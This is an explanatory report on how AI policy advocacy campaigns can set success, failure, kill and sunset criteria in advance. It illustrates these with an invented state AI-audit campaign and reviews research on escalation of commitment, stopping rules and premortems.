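# Setting success and stopping criteria in advance for AI advocacy and policy projects

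## What it means to set success and stopping criteria in advance

Setting success and stopping criteria in advance means writing down, before a project starts, which results will count as success, which will count as failure, and what will end the work. Mountaineers do this when they set a time for turning back, and some poker players do it when they set a limit on their losses before they play. This is harder in AI advocacy and policy work, where people spend donated money trying to change what governments do about AI and may wait years to learn whether they changed anything.

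AI advocacy and policy work takes several forms. Lobbyists try to persuade legislators and officials to pass, amend or reject particular measures. Public campaigns try to influence voters and the press. Policy researchers supply analysis and draft text for other people to use, and training programmes prepare people for policy jobs. Many organisations mix these. The Transparency Coalition, a US advocacy group, describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* how its staff offered input on bill language in Illinois and testified at hearings in California.

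US tax law limits how much a charity (a "501(c)(3)" organisation) may lobby. Under the main formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend up to $175,000 of that on lobbying, and one that lobbies too much may lose its tax exemption. According to the IRS, however, a "501(c)(4)" social welfare organisation may lobby as its sole or primary activity.

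### An invented campaign

Suppose a 501(c)(4) group has $2 million from a single funder and two years, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, to get one US state to pass a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The legislature sits from January to May each year and accepts no new bills after 1 February.

The goal is realistic. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when its governor signed a bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition reports that two other states have gone part of the way: California set up a registry of AI auditors and a process for writing audit standards, and Virginia directed a commission to recommend how to license auditors. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed from the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after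 months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

The campaign would surely call Illinois a win, and surely not New York, but its staff could disagree about California. It is better for them to have that argument before they have a result to defend.

### The terms

A *success criterion* is a result, stated before the work begins, that will count as the project having worked. A *failure criterion*, also stated in advance, is a result that will count as the project not having worked. Neither commits anyone to ending the project.

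A project needs a stopping rule, which can take two forms. A *kill criterion* is a condition, stated in advance and usually with a date attached, that ends the project if it is met. A *sunset rule* is an end date, fixed in advance, after which the project stops unless someone decides to renew it. A sunset rule ends the project even if nothing much happens and nobody acts, whereas a kill criterion alone would let it continue.

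A *tripwire* is weaker than a stopping criterion. It is a condition, stated in advance, that forces a review, and the reviewers may decide to continue the project unchanged.

*Preregistration* means placing a dated copy of the criteria, before the results come in, where nobody can quietly alter it. The word comes from science. FORRT's *Preregistration* describes a time-stamped research plan, usually lodged with an independent party, that lets outsiders see what the researchers changed afterwards. *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs*, a paper in a psychology methods journal, points out that scientists have also used the word more loosely, for different documents written at different times, some of them never registered anywhere. In this report, a plan in a shared folder that the team can edit does not count as preregistered.

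Failing to meet a success criterion does not always mean a project should stop. Suppose a group had named a New York audit law as its success criterion. When the audit clause disappeared, the group failed by its own standard, but it still had a reason to continue. Illinois went on to pass an audit requirement, and a group that loses in one state can reuse much of what it built (draft text, expert witnesses, answers to the industry's objections) in the next. A group that expected this from the start could sensibly have written a failure criterion for New York without a kill criterion. But it should not leave out the failure criterion and later describe New York as a partial victory.

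Suppose the invented campaign wins and the governor signs its bill at the end of May 2028. If the campaign has spent its money at an even rate, about $580,000 is left. The staff are experienced and there is plenty to do. In Illinois, for example, NYU Stern argues that developers still have to publish frameworks concrete enough to audit, and auditors still have to work out their methods. But helping a state agency and a young profession carry out a law is a different job from getting the law passed. A kill criterion can cover success too, because its definition isn't limited to bad news. It could be "the campaign closes 90 days after the governor signs." Anyone who wants to work on implementation can then propose it as a new project, and the funder can compare it with other uses of the money.

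A sunset rule applies regardless of what the project has achieved. If the bill has passed one chamber by 31 December 2028 and its sponsor promises a vote in the spring, the campaign still ends that day unless the funder renews it, which it may well do. Ending under a sunset rule is therefore not evidence that the project failed, and treating it as failure will make organisations afraid of end dates.

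### A state and a date

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, did much to popularize the term "kill criteria" with her book *Quit* (2022). She argues in The Art of Manliness' *When to Quit* that the best kill criteria combine "a state and a date". Drake gives the template in *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit*: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit."

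Duke's favourite illustration comes from Everest. Before climbers leave the highest camp for the summit at about midnight, they accept a turnaround time of 1 pm. Anyone who is not at the summit (the state) by 1 pm (the date) must go down, however close it looks, because starting down later makes it too likely that they will reach the dangerous southeast ridge after dark.

Her other example is closer to advocacy. A person with a new humanities doctorate wants a permanent academic post. Duke advises them to look up how long people usually take to get one, mark the date when that time will be up, and do something else if they don't have a post by then. Without the date, each postdoc or temporary teaching job feels like a step forward, which Duke calls the illusion of progress, and the person can go on taking them indefinitely.

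Campaigns produce many events that can be read as progress, such as a meeting with a legislator, a published opinion piece, or a committee hearing that is scheduled and then postponed. These have some value, and on almost any day the director of the audit campaign could point to one and sincerely say that the work is going well. "We will stop if it isn't working" is therefore not a kill criterion. It doesn't define "isn't working", so two people looking at the same facts can disagree about whether the condition has been met. It also sets no date when anyone has to check. The whole decision stays with the people immersed in the campaign, as it would have without a written criterion.

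Some of Duke's own examples have no date. She has advised sales teams to drop a prospect who wants to talk only about price at the first meeting. This works without a date because the team can check the condition at that meeting. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, a short guide based on her book, suggests pursuing a sales lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room." That condition is less reliable without a date, since a hopeful seller can always try again next month. A date matters most when the condition is that something has *not* happened, because no particular event shows that it has been met. For example, a team that plans to stop if no legislator will sponsor its bill needs a deadline, but a team that plans to stop if the governor vetoes the bill does not.

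### Good and bad criteria for the audit campaign

| Kind | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The state takes meaningful action on AI accountability. | By 31 December 2028 the governor has signed a law that makes every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with its own published safety framework. |
| Failure criterion | We fail to build momentum. | By 31 December 2028 neither chamber has passed a bill with an audit requirement, or the governor has signed an AI safety law that lost its audit requirement on the way. |
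| Kill criterion | We will stop if it isn't working. | If no member of the majority party has introduced an audit bill by 1 February 2028, the campaign closes by 31 March 2028 and returns the unspent money. |
| Tripwire | We will keep an eye on Washington. | If either house of Congress passes a bill that would override state audit laws, the campaign's board and the funder meet within 14 days to decide whether to continue. |
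| Sunset rule | The campaign runs for two years, with scope to extend. | Funding ends on 31 December 2028. Renewal needs a new proposal and a vote of the funder's board, in which campaign staff take no part. |
| Preregistration | The criteria are in the team's strategy document. | On 1 January 2027 the campaign lodges the criteria with an outside body, which time-stamps them and keeps every later version. |

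The success criterion takes longest to write, because "independent audit" can mean many things. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, has terms that a campaign could borrow. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. The campaign also has to choose what the auditor checks. Illinois chose the modest option. NYU Stern notes that its auditors verify that a developer has followed its own published framework and do not judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The criterion in the table accepts an audit of that kind. A funder who thinks such audits are worth little should learn this in January 2027, not after the campaign has declared success.

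The success and failure criteria deliberately leave a gap between them. If one chamber passes the bill and the other lets it die, the campaign has met neither, and the result is inconclusive. Stating this in advance makes it harder to call such a result a success later.

The kill criterion's date comes from the legislative calendar. After 1 February 2028, no new bill can enter the last session that the budget covers, so further spending on a campaign without a sponsor would achieve little. Closing by the end of March would save about $750,000.

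### If-then commitments are something else

AI companies also publish conditions in advance, in confusingly similar terms. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky describes "if-then commitments": if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deploying or developing the model if they are not. His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar frameworks by then.

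These if-then commitments bind the people who build models and depend on tests of what a model can do, whereas the criteria in the table bind people who try to influence policy and are triggered by a vote or a signature. Karnofsky also uses "tripwire" differently, to mean the level of capability at which the promised safeguards become compulsory, while an advocacy project's tripwire requires only a review.

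The two overlap in the subject of the audit campaign. If-then commitments began as voluntary promises, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text requires large developers, from 2028, to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what mitigations they apply. An auditor under such a law would check whether a developer had kept to what it published, but the campaigners would still need separate criteria for when to stop campaigning.

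### The case for deciding early

Criteria set in advance may override what staff learn later. In February 2028, the campaign's staff will know far more about the legislature than they did when they wrote the criteria. The basic case for advance criteria is that they are worth having despite this drawback. It assumes that people's judgement worsens once they are invested in a project, that they can specify good criteria beforehand, and that they will obey the criteria when the time comes.

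Duke supports the first premise with a line from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that the worst time to make a decision is when you are "in it". In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, she says people recommend closing projects too late because they fear having wasted their effort and fear what quitting will do to their careers. In an interview with The Art of Manliness, she gives the example of Harold Staw, a retail chief executive who refused to give up the failing California stores he had built himself, while his Texas stores were booming. His son Barry became a leading researcher on *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The director of an advocacy group has the same reasons to keep going, and also has staff whose jobs end with the campaign. If this premise is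 false, there is no reason to set criteria in advance, and it is more sensible to wait and decide with fuller information.

Duke qualifies the second premise. In remarks reported by Russell in *Goals Should Come With a Warning*, she concedes that nobody can foresee every circumstance that should make them stop, so people should return to their kill criteria periodically and set new ones. That advice is reasonable, but it is in tension with the first premise, because invested people who rewrite their criteria halfway through will do so with the same poor judgement. Fixing the review dates beforehand helps a little, and so does giving an outsider the final say. A deeper problem is that a legislature, unlike a mountain summit, can change during the project. An election can remove the sponsor, or a scandal at an AI company can make a hopeless bill popular in a week. Badly chosen criteria then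 produce a *false stop*, which ends a project that was worth continuing, or a *false continuation*, which prolongs one that should have ended.

The third premise is that people will obey the criteria they set. Duke told The Art of Manliness that climbers do not follow turnaround times perfectly, but that more follow them than don't. She gave no figures, and experiments on stopping are a firmer test than anecdotes from Everest. There is reason to expect campaigners to do worse than climbers, since a climber may die by ignoring the rule while a campaigner keeps a salary. Duke also recommends letting someone outside the project decide whether to stop. The funder is the natural choice for the audit campaign, and could withhold the money for the last nine months of 2028 until a majority-party legislator has introduced the bill.

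## Whether rules set in advance make people stop

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, reported experimental evidence of escalation of commitment, in which people increase their commitment to a failing choice when they are personally responsible for it. The usual explanation is self-justification. As Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) explain in *Vicarious entrapment*, failure threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they invest again in the hope of proving that they were right. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a set of preregistered replications, found only partial support for Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the projects that looked more promising.

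Other experiments, described below, still find many people continuing with projects they should drop. The doubt is mostly about whether personal responsibility causes this, which affects the choice of remedy.

### Targets, and who sets them

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project was going badly. Three worked best: setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed, making a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding, and judging people on how they reached a decision instead of on how it turned out. The first is close to a kill criterion, although a change of policy need not mean closing the project.

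The last two have done badly in other studies. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) had already tried to make failure less threatening in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, with 123 employees of an international engineering firm. The employees read that the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a sale, that $60,000 was gone, and that the customer would probably buy from a competitor. They could save the remaining $40,000 or risk it on a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. This is a bad bet, since it costs $40,000 and returns $20,000 on average. Telling people that the original decision had shown good judgement did not reduce escalation.

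FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the results of *Deescalation strategies* on judging people by their process. In that attempt, published in 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no effect with materials close to the originals, then found none with a stronger version. They tested only this kind of accountability, so their results neither support nor weaken the finding about minimum targets.

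*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports a less encouraging result for kill criteria. In controlled experiments, senior executives deciding whether to continue with a new product after a failed launch were strongly biased towards continuing. The experiments tested five decision aids. Giving executives better information, or asking them to commit at launch to a decision rule of their own, did little to reduce the bias. The two aids that worked best were committing executives to a rule set for them and bringing in a new decision maker for the stop-or-go decision, with the new decision maker doing marginally better. No aid removed the bias completely.

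People use Annie Duke's template ("If by (date), I have/haven't...") to write rules for themselves, and rules of this kind did little for these executives.

The two studies may not conflict. If Simonson and Staw's participants were given their targets, both studies favour rules set by someone else. If the participants chose their own targets, the studies do disagree. Part of the disagreement could come from judging success by different standards, because a technique can be among the best of several and still leave most of the bias in place. The timing of the executives' rules may matter too. Someone who writes a stopping rule at launch has just decided that the product is a good idea, and may choose a threshold so low that the product is almost certain to meet it. Or they may choose a sensible threshold and later feel entitled to change it because they set it themselves. An outsider who reviews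 the criteria before the start can catch a low threshold, but only an outsider who is there at the end can prevent the threshold from being changed later.

More recent research also suggests that the source of a target matters. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024) with 208 participants. People escalated most when pursuing goals they had set themselves, less when someone had assigned the goals, and least when they had inherited them. Responsibility did not explain the difference. The experiments tested goals rather than stopping rules, but the pattern matches that of the 1997 executives.

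### How people discount bad news

Better information may have helped the executives so little because they already had the bad news and discounted it. According to Liang's *The goal is attainable* (2021), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) concluded that managers persisted with a product because they held on to their first, favourable beliefs about it when negative information arrived, rather than because they were responsible for the launch. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) looked for bias earlier, in the information people seek out, and found none in three experiments. Nickel and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people can still be biased in how they process what they find.

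The director of the audit campaign could therefore be honest and still escalate. He could accurately report a discouraging vote count to the funder and add that two of the "no" votes are not firm, which he may well believe.

A stopping rule is supposed to help here, because it settles what the number means before anyone sees it. Liang's experiments show how this can go wrong. He gave 128 MBA students a case, adapted from the earlier studies, about a company that makes valves for cars. Some students had launched the new valve themselves, and the others took over the decision from a previous manager. He also told half of the students that the product's market share must be at least 25%. All the students then learned that its share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two. In a second experiment, with 129 students, the minimum was 10%, the share fell from 11% to 9.5%, and the instructions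 explicitly said that a product below the minimum should be terminated.

The table gives the percentage of students who chose to continue.

| Who decided | 25% minimum | No minimum | 10% minimum | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager who had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% | 65% | 60% |
| A new manager | 68.8% | 35.5% | 56% | 25% |

In both experiments, the product had missed the minimum, and most of the students who knew about the minimum continued anyway. New managers were about twice as likely to continue with a rule as without one. Among managers who had launched the product, the differences were not statistically significant. Liang's explanation is that a stopping rule becomes a goal of its own. It is easier to reach than the real goal, so people measure the product against it, and a product at 23.75% seems to have almost reached it. Consistent with this, new managers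 who had the rule rated the same results as less negative, and the target as more attainable, than new managers without it.

The participants were students who spent about half an hour on a case with nothing at stake, and the experiments tested only near misses. The results might have been different for a product at 12% against a minimum of 25%. Liang still recommends that companies use stopping rules, but wants them to train the people who apply the rules.

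The audit campaign's kill criterion (no bill from a majority-party member by 1 February 2028) has the same weakness. Suppose that on that day a majority-party senator has a draft bill but says she ran out of time to file it. The criterion has been met, because no bill was filed and the session accepts no new ones, yet the campaign will look closer to success than ever. It would help to add to the criterion in 2027 that a promised or half-drafted bill doesn't count.

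A campaign could also start working to meet the criterion rather than to pass the law. If it needs a sponsor by February, it can usually look for a legislator who will file a bill as a favour and then forget about it. That would meet the criterion without bringing the law any closer. So whoever checks the criterion should also ask how likely the governor is to sign an audit law by December. Liang similarly advises companies to turn decision makers' attention back to the ultimate goal.

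### Handing the decision to someone new

In Liang's experiments, changing the manager made a large difference when there was no stopping rule. In the first experiment, 35.5% of new managers continued the product, compared with 66.7% of managers who had launched it. Barton and colleagues found conditional support for the same remedy among the engineering firm's employees. With the 1997 result, these findings make a new decision maker the best-supported of the remedies researchers have tried.

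Handing the decision to someone new does not always work. Two experiments in Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey's *Preference-based escalation* (2009) separated being responsible for a choice from preferring it. Responsible people persisted more, but only because they favoured the chosen course more strongly. People who preferred it but had not been responsible for choosing it reinvested about as much and persisted about as long. On this account, a new decision maker helps when they are less keen on the project, so handing the decision to a colleague who has long supported it would be no improvement.

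How a project is funded may also matter. Many companies use a stage-gate process, in which a project must win approval at each of several stages before it receives more funds. This is the setting named in the title of *Stage-Gate Escalation*. *Do we really need to change the decision maker?* (2016), by Abhijit Guha and two members of the 1997 team, revisits that team's remedy in the context of real options, meaning investments that buy the chance to decide later. Its subtitle describes the results on escalation as counterintuitive. The case for a new decision maker may therefore be weaker for a campaign whose funder pays in instalments and decides each time whether to go on.

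A new decision maker may also not see the bad news. Barton and colleagues recount a warning from Staw and his co-author Ross that bad news gets filtered on its way up an organisation, because the people closest to a project are unlikely to pass on unflattering forecasts. A funder who is new to the decision but relies on the campaign director's quarterly report is still working from the director's beliefs.

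### The fear of stopping too soon

Besides wanting to justify a past decision, people imagine how they would feel if they dropped a project and it turned out to be a good one. Nickel and colleagues studied this in managers who make decisions about new products.

In their first experiment, 126 managers reviewed an airbag sensor before its launch. Top management expected products to make at least €500,000 a year in profit, €30 million in sales and a 30% market share. The sensor's forecasts fell short of all three, at €250,000, €21.5 million and 22.5%, and launching it would cost another €3 million. Still, 47% of the managers recommended going ahead. They had known the benchmarks beforehand, but nobody had told them that missing the benchmarks meant stopping. People who have a success criterion but no stopping criterion are in much the same position.

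The experiment also gave the managers different histories. Half read that they had earlier backed a brake sensor that failed. The other half read that they had advised against launching one, and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. The second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was modest, and individual responses varied widely.

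A second study measured expected regret directly among 176 managers. Those who expected to regret dropping a project were more willing to fund it, and those who expected to regret continuing were less willing. The evidence that past failures produce these regrets is weaker. The type of earlier failure had no reliable effect on either kind of regret across the whole group, only among managers with particular motivational dispositions. Some of the link between regret and funding may also run the other way, since a manager who already likes a project will expect to regret losing it.

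AI policy gives advocates many occasions for this kind of regret. Suppose a group had closed in despair when New York dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois had then passed one. The group's director would remember that the next time a bill stalled. Keeping going might be the right decision, since some stalled bills do recover, but the memory wouldn't help predict whether this particular bill will.

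### From product launches to advocacy

All of this evidence is about companies, mostly invented ones. Stopping rules seem to be rare even in companies. Liang notes that Sarangee and colleagues (2014) found no teams that reported using them against escalation. There are three reasons to be careful about applying these results to advocacy.

Feedback in advocacy is slower and harder to interpret than in product development. The valve company's managers saw a market share figure each year. The audit campaign's first kill date falls thirteen months after it starts, and until then its staff have only meetings, hearings and expressions of interest to judge progress by. An experiment by Bragger and colleagues (2003, summarised by Nickel and colleagues) found that earlier success makes people slower to leave a failing venture, particularly when the feedback is equivocal. This suggests that escalation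 will be worse in advocacy than in product development, and worst among campaigners who have won before.

The aim is also moral. People take jobs in AI advocacy largely because they think the cause is important, so they start with the strong preference that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found to underlie persistence. But a moral aim can also make persistence reasonable. Stopping the audit campaign on 1 February 2028 would save about $750,000. Suppose the funder would gladly pay $20 million for a good audit law. Continuing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting one by at least 3.75 percentage points. The director may think it would raise the chance by 5 points and a sceptic may think 1, and no data available in February will show which of them is right. The managers in the airbag case had forecasts and benchmarks in the same units, but the director and the sceptic disagree about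 a small probability of something very valuable, so it is easy to mistake escalation for a considered bet, or a considered bet for escalation.

Finally, a campaign has no sales figure, so it has to build its rule from events, such as the introduction of a bill or a committee vote. Events are more clear-cut than market shares, since a bill either exists or doesn't, but they are less informative. From a market share of 9.5%, managers can estimate roughly how much money they will lose, whereas a bill might lack a sponsor because the idea is hopeless or because the obvious sponsor is busy with the budget.

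Another limitation of the experiments, which matters more for advocacy than for products, is that in nearly all of them the project was failing by design, so stopping was the right answer. An aid that made people stop every project would have scored perfectly. The results therefore show which arrangements help people stop failing projects, but give almost no evidence of how often the same arrangements would make people stop good ones. Nickel and colleagues observe that abandoned opportunities are hard to count even in business, because companies often recognise them only when a competitor succeeds. A new decision maker, who knows less about the statehouse than the director does, could easily stop more good projects by mistake.

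### Who should set the rule and who should apply it

The funder, or somebody else outside the campaign, should have the final say on the threshold, because the 1997 experiments give little reason to expect much from a rule that staff write and adopt alone. Staff should supply the facts for setting it, since they know when the legislature stops taking bills and which committee chairs matter, and a rule written without them will probably be bad. A premortem might help staff choose better criteria, but whether they will follow those criteria is a separate question.

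The person who applies the rule should neither have chosen the project nor be fond of it. The programme officer who recommended the $2 million grant is outside the campaign, but she is unsuitable because she chose it and her reputation is tied to it. A colleague who had no part in the grant but has argued for years that audits are the most promising AI policy is also unsuitable. People who know enough about AI legislation to judge the campaign will often have such views, so a funder may have to accept someone with less expertise and give them more time. That person should check the legislature's records and speak to the supposed sponsor, as well as read the director's report.

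For the audit campaign, the funder could settle the February criterion, including the line about half-drafted bills, with the staff before it pays out any money. On 2 February 2028, a person who had no hand in the grant would check whether the bill exists. The director could argue for an exception, and might be right to, but would have no vote on it. Most of Liang's students ignored their rule, which they could do by ticking a different box, so the funder should also set up the grant so that the money stops unless this person releases it.

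## Premortems and what they add

A campaign's staff usually know better than anyone how it could fail, but they may not want to say so in front of the director who designed it. McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, describes a class in which the psychologist Gary Klein demonstrated this reluctance. He let the participants read an agenda with some oddities in it and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, but hands shot up when he asked who had silently questioned it.

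Klein devised the premortem to get people to voice doubts about a plan that they would otherwise keep to themselves. A team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. The list helps the team improve its plan, and it can also show whoever sets the stopping rules which failures to watch for.

### Klein's procedure

The procedure in Klein (2007), *Performing a Project Premortem*, has five steps:

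1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. Nobody repeats a reason, and they go on until they have recorded them all.
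5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, team members assume the project has failed and show their skill by explaining why. An ordinary risk meeting, where they discuss what might go wrong, invites them to defend the plan. Klein describes a project to supply military planners with new algorithms. One team member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, but during the premortem he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

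Other versions of the premortem add steps at the end. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, which summarises a 2003 book by Klein, the team immediately addresses the two or three most worrying items, then reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott gives people two more minutes to write down what they personally can do to prevent a fiasco.

None of these versions addresses whether the project should go ahead. Koller and Lovallo explain that a premortem comes after the decision to proceed and is not meant to change it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a premortem generally wouldn't cause people to abandon a plan, though they would probably improve it. A team that wants stopping rules from a premortem therefore has to add its own step for setting them.

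### More reasons, and perhaps better ones

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened raises people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the study found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

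The stronger version has spread. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, describes the result as a 30% gain in accuracy. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem*, a guide from an organisation Annie Duke co-founded, restates it as a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes. But a team that lists thirteen reasons instead of ten gains nothing if the extra three are padding.

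Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did look at quality. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe problems that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

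This is the best evidence that premortems produce useful lists, although it comes from only about 17 to 25 teams. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis on the same research, Gallop cautiously reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

Records from real projects support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The sessions lasted around three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per premortem. Of the 425 risks entered in the projects' formal registers, 74% came from the premortems and 26% from later reviews. EFCOG had no comparison group, so these figures can't show that another method would have found fewer risks. The 26% does suggest that even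 a productive premortem misses many risks.

### Confidence falls, then partly recovers

Premortems also make people less confident in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed cut confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect in *Premortem*, where 53 students assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence.

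In the epidemic study, the students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. Some of that recovery may have been justified, since solutions improve a plan. But it gives a campaign a reason to draft its stopping rules right after the team lists reasons for failure, before it discusses solutions and becomes more optimistic again.

Also, lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. A funder may support the audit campaign knowing that it has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the staff already believe the same, a premortem that lowers their estimate to one in twenty could make them give up on a reasonable bet.

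### Outside causes and no extra action

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), which Duke also co-wrote, is the largest test of premortems described here. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. In the largest study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs. Another 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals, and the 85 people in the pilot predicted how many anagrams they would solve. The researchers paid everyone except the health group according to their results.

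After making a prediction or setting a goal, people in the premortem condition imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, the comparison groups imagined doing well (a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating their prediction, and reported their confidence.

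The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. People who did the premortem also did no more than the other groups to improve their results.

This may not apply directly to a campaign, for two reasons. The participants were individuals making bets and pursuing personal goals, whereas Klein designed the premortem for teams, in which a colleague can point out a mistake that the person who made it would overlook. Explanations that blame outside factors are also often correct in sport, because people predicting a playoff can't influence the games. The second reason matters little for health goals or anagrams, though, and the authors report the bias across their varied domains.

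The finding on action also fits what happened in real teams. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year of making video games. Their premortems produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One common worry was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Yet few of the teams scaled their designs back, even though they could describe the problem and its solution.

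### Why this is worse in politics

After a campaign fails, its organizers can always find an outside cause, and often that cause is real. Anyone who had campaigned for New York's lost audit requirement could reasonably blame the industry. But they might also have chosen a weak sponsor, or never asked the sponsor to promise to keep the audit clause. They couldn't tell how much each of these mattered, because the legislative session can't be rerun.

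A premortem could make this worse by giving the team excuses in advance. Suppose the audit campaign's premortem lists "the industry lobbied against us" as a possible reason for failure, and in 2028 the industry does lobby and the bill stalls. If the team never decided what it would do in that case, the director can tell the funder that the team saw this coming, which makes the campaign look well run, and ask for another year.

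McDermott's extra question about what each person can do is a sensible response because it directs attention to causes within the team's control, though Gandhi and colleagues did not test it. The funder could also bring in people with less to protect. EFCOG recommends adding a "wild card" member from outside the project team. For the audit campaign, this might be a former committee clerk or a lobbyist who has worked for technology companies. Koller and Lovallo add that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session, so the campaign's director should take part but not lead it.

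### Turning the list into criteria

Wharton Executive Education (2023) describes a team that worked out what to watch for during its project and which problems might be too hard to overcome. The team ended up with kill criteria and a plan for the other obstacles. None of the experiments above tested this use of a premortem, so the case for it rests on the practical argument that a team will write better criteria if it has first thought about how it could fail.

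The funder and staff can begin by sorting the imagined causes of failure by what the team can do about them. If the team controls a cause, it should change the plan and set a date to check that it has done so. If a cause is outside its control but can be seen coming, the team may be able to turn it into a tripwire or a kill criterion. No criterion will help with causes the team can neither control nor see in time, so these belong in the estimate of the campaign's chances before the funder pays.

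Each usable cause of failure then needs a state, a date and a consequence. The consequence can be quitting, as it always is in Duke's template, or a review.

Suppose the audit campaign holds its premortem in December 2026, before the funder signs the grant agreement. The leader announces that it is January 2029 and the campaign has failed. The table shows six causes the team might come up with, the last in answer to a separate question.

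| Imagined cause | What the team can do | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The draft bill was late, and legislators had already chosen their priorities. | Control it | Tripwire: if an outside lawyer has not approved a complete draft by 1 September 2027, the board meets within 14 days to decide who will finish it and whether to go on. |
| Nobody in the majority party wanted to sponsor the bill. | See it early | Tripwire: if no majority-party member has agreed in writing to introduce the bill by 1 November 2027, the board and funder meet within 14 days. The kill criterion of 1 February 2028 still applies. |
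| The committee chair never held a vote. | See it early | Kill criterion: if no committee has approved the bill by 15 April 2028, the campaign closes by 31 May and returns the unspent money. |
| The sponsor traded away the audit requirement to save the rest of the bill. | See it early | Tripwire: if at any time before 31 May 2028 the bill loses its audit requirement, the board meets within two days to decide whether to oppose it. |
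| A flood took up the last weeks of the session. | Neither | None. |
| The bill became law and did harm. | See it early | Kill criterion: if on 30 April 2028, or any later day before the final vote, the bill lets a clean audit shield a developer from lawsuits, the campaign publicly opposes it and closes by 31 May. |

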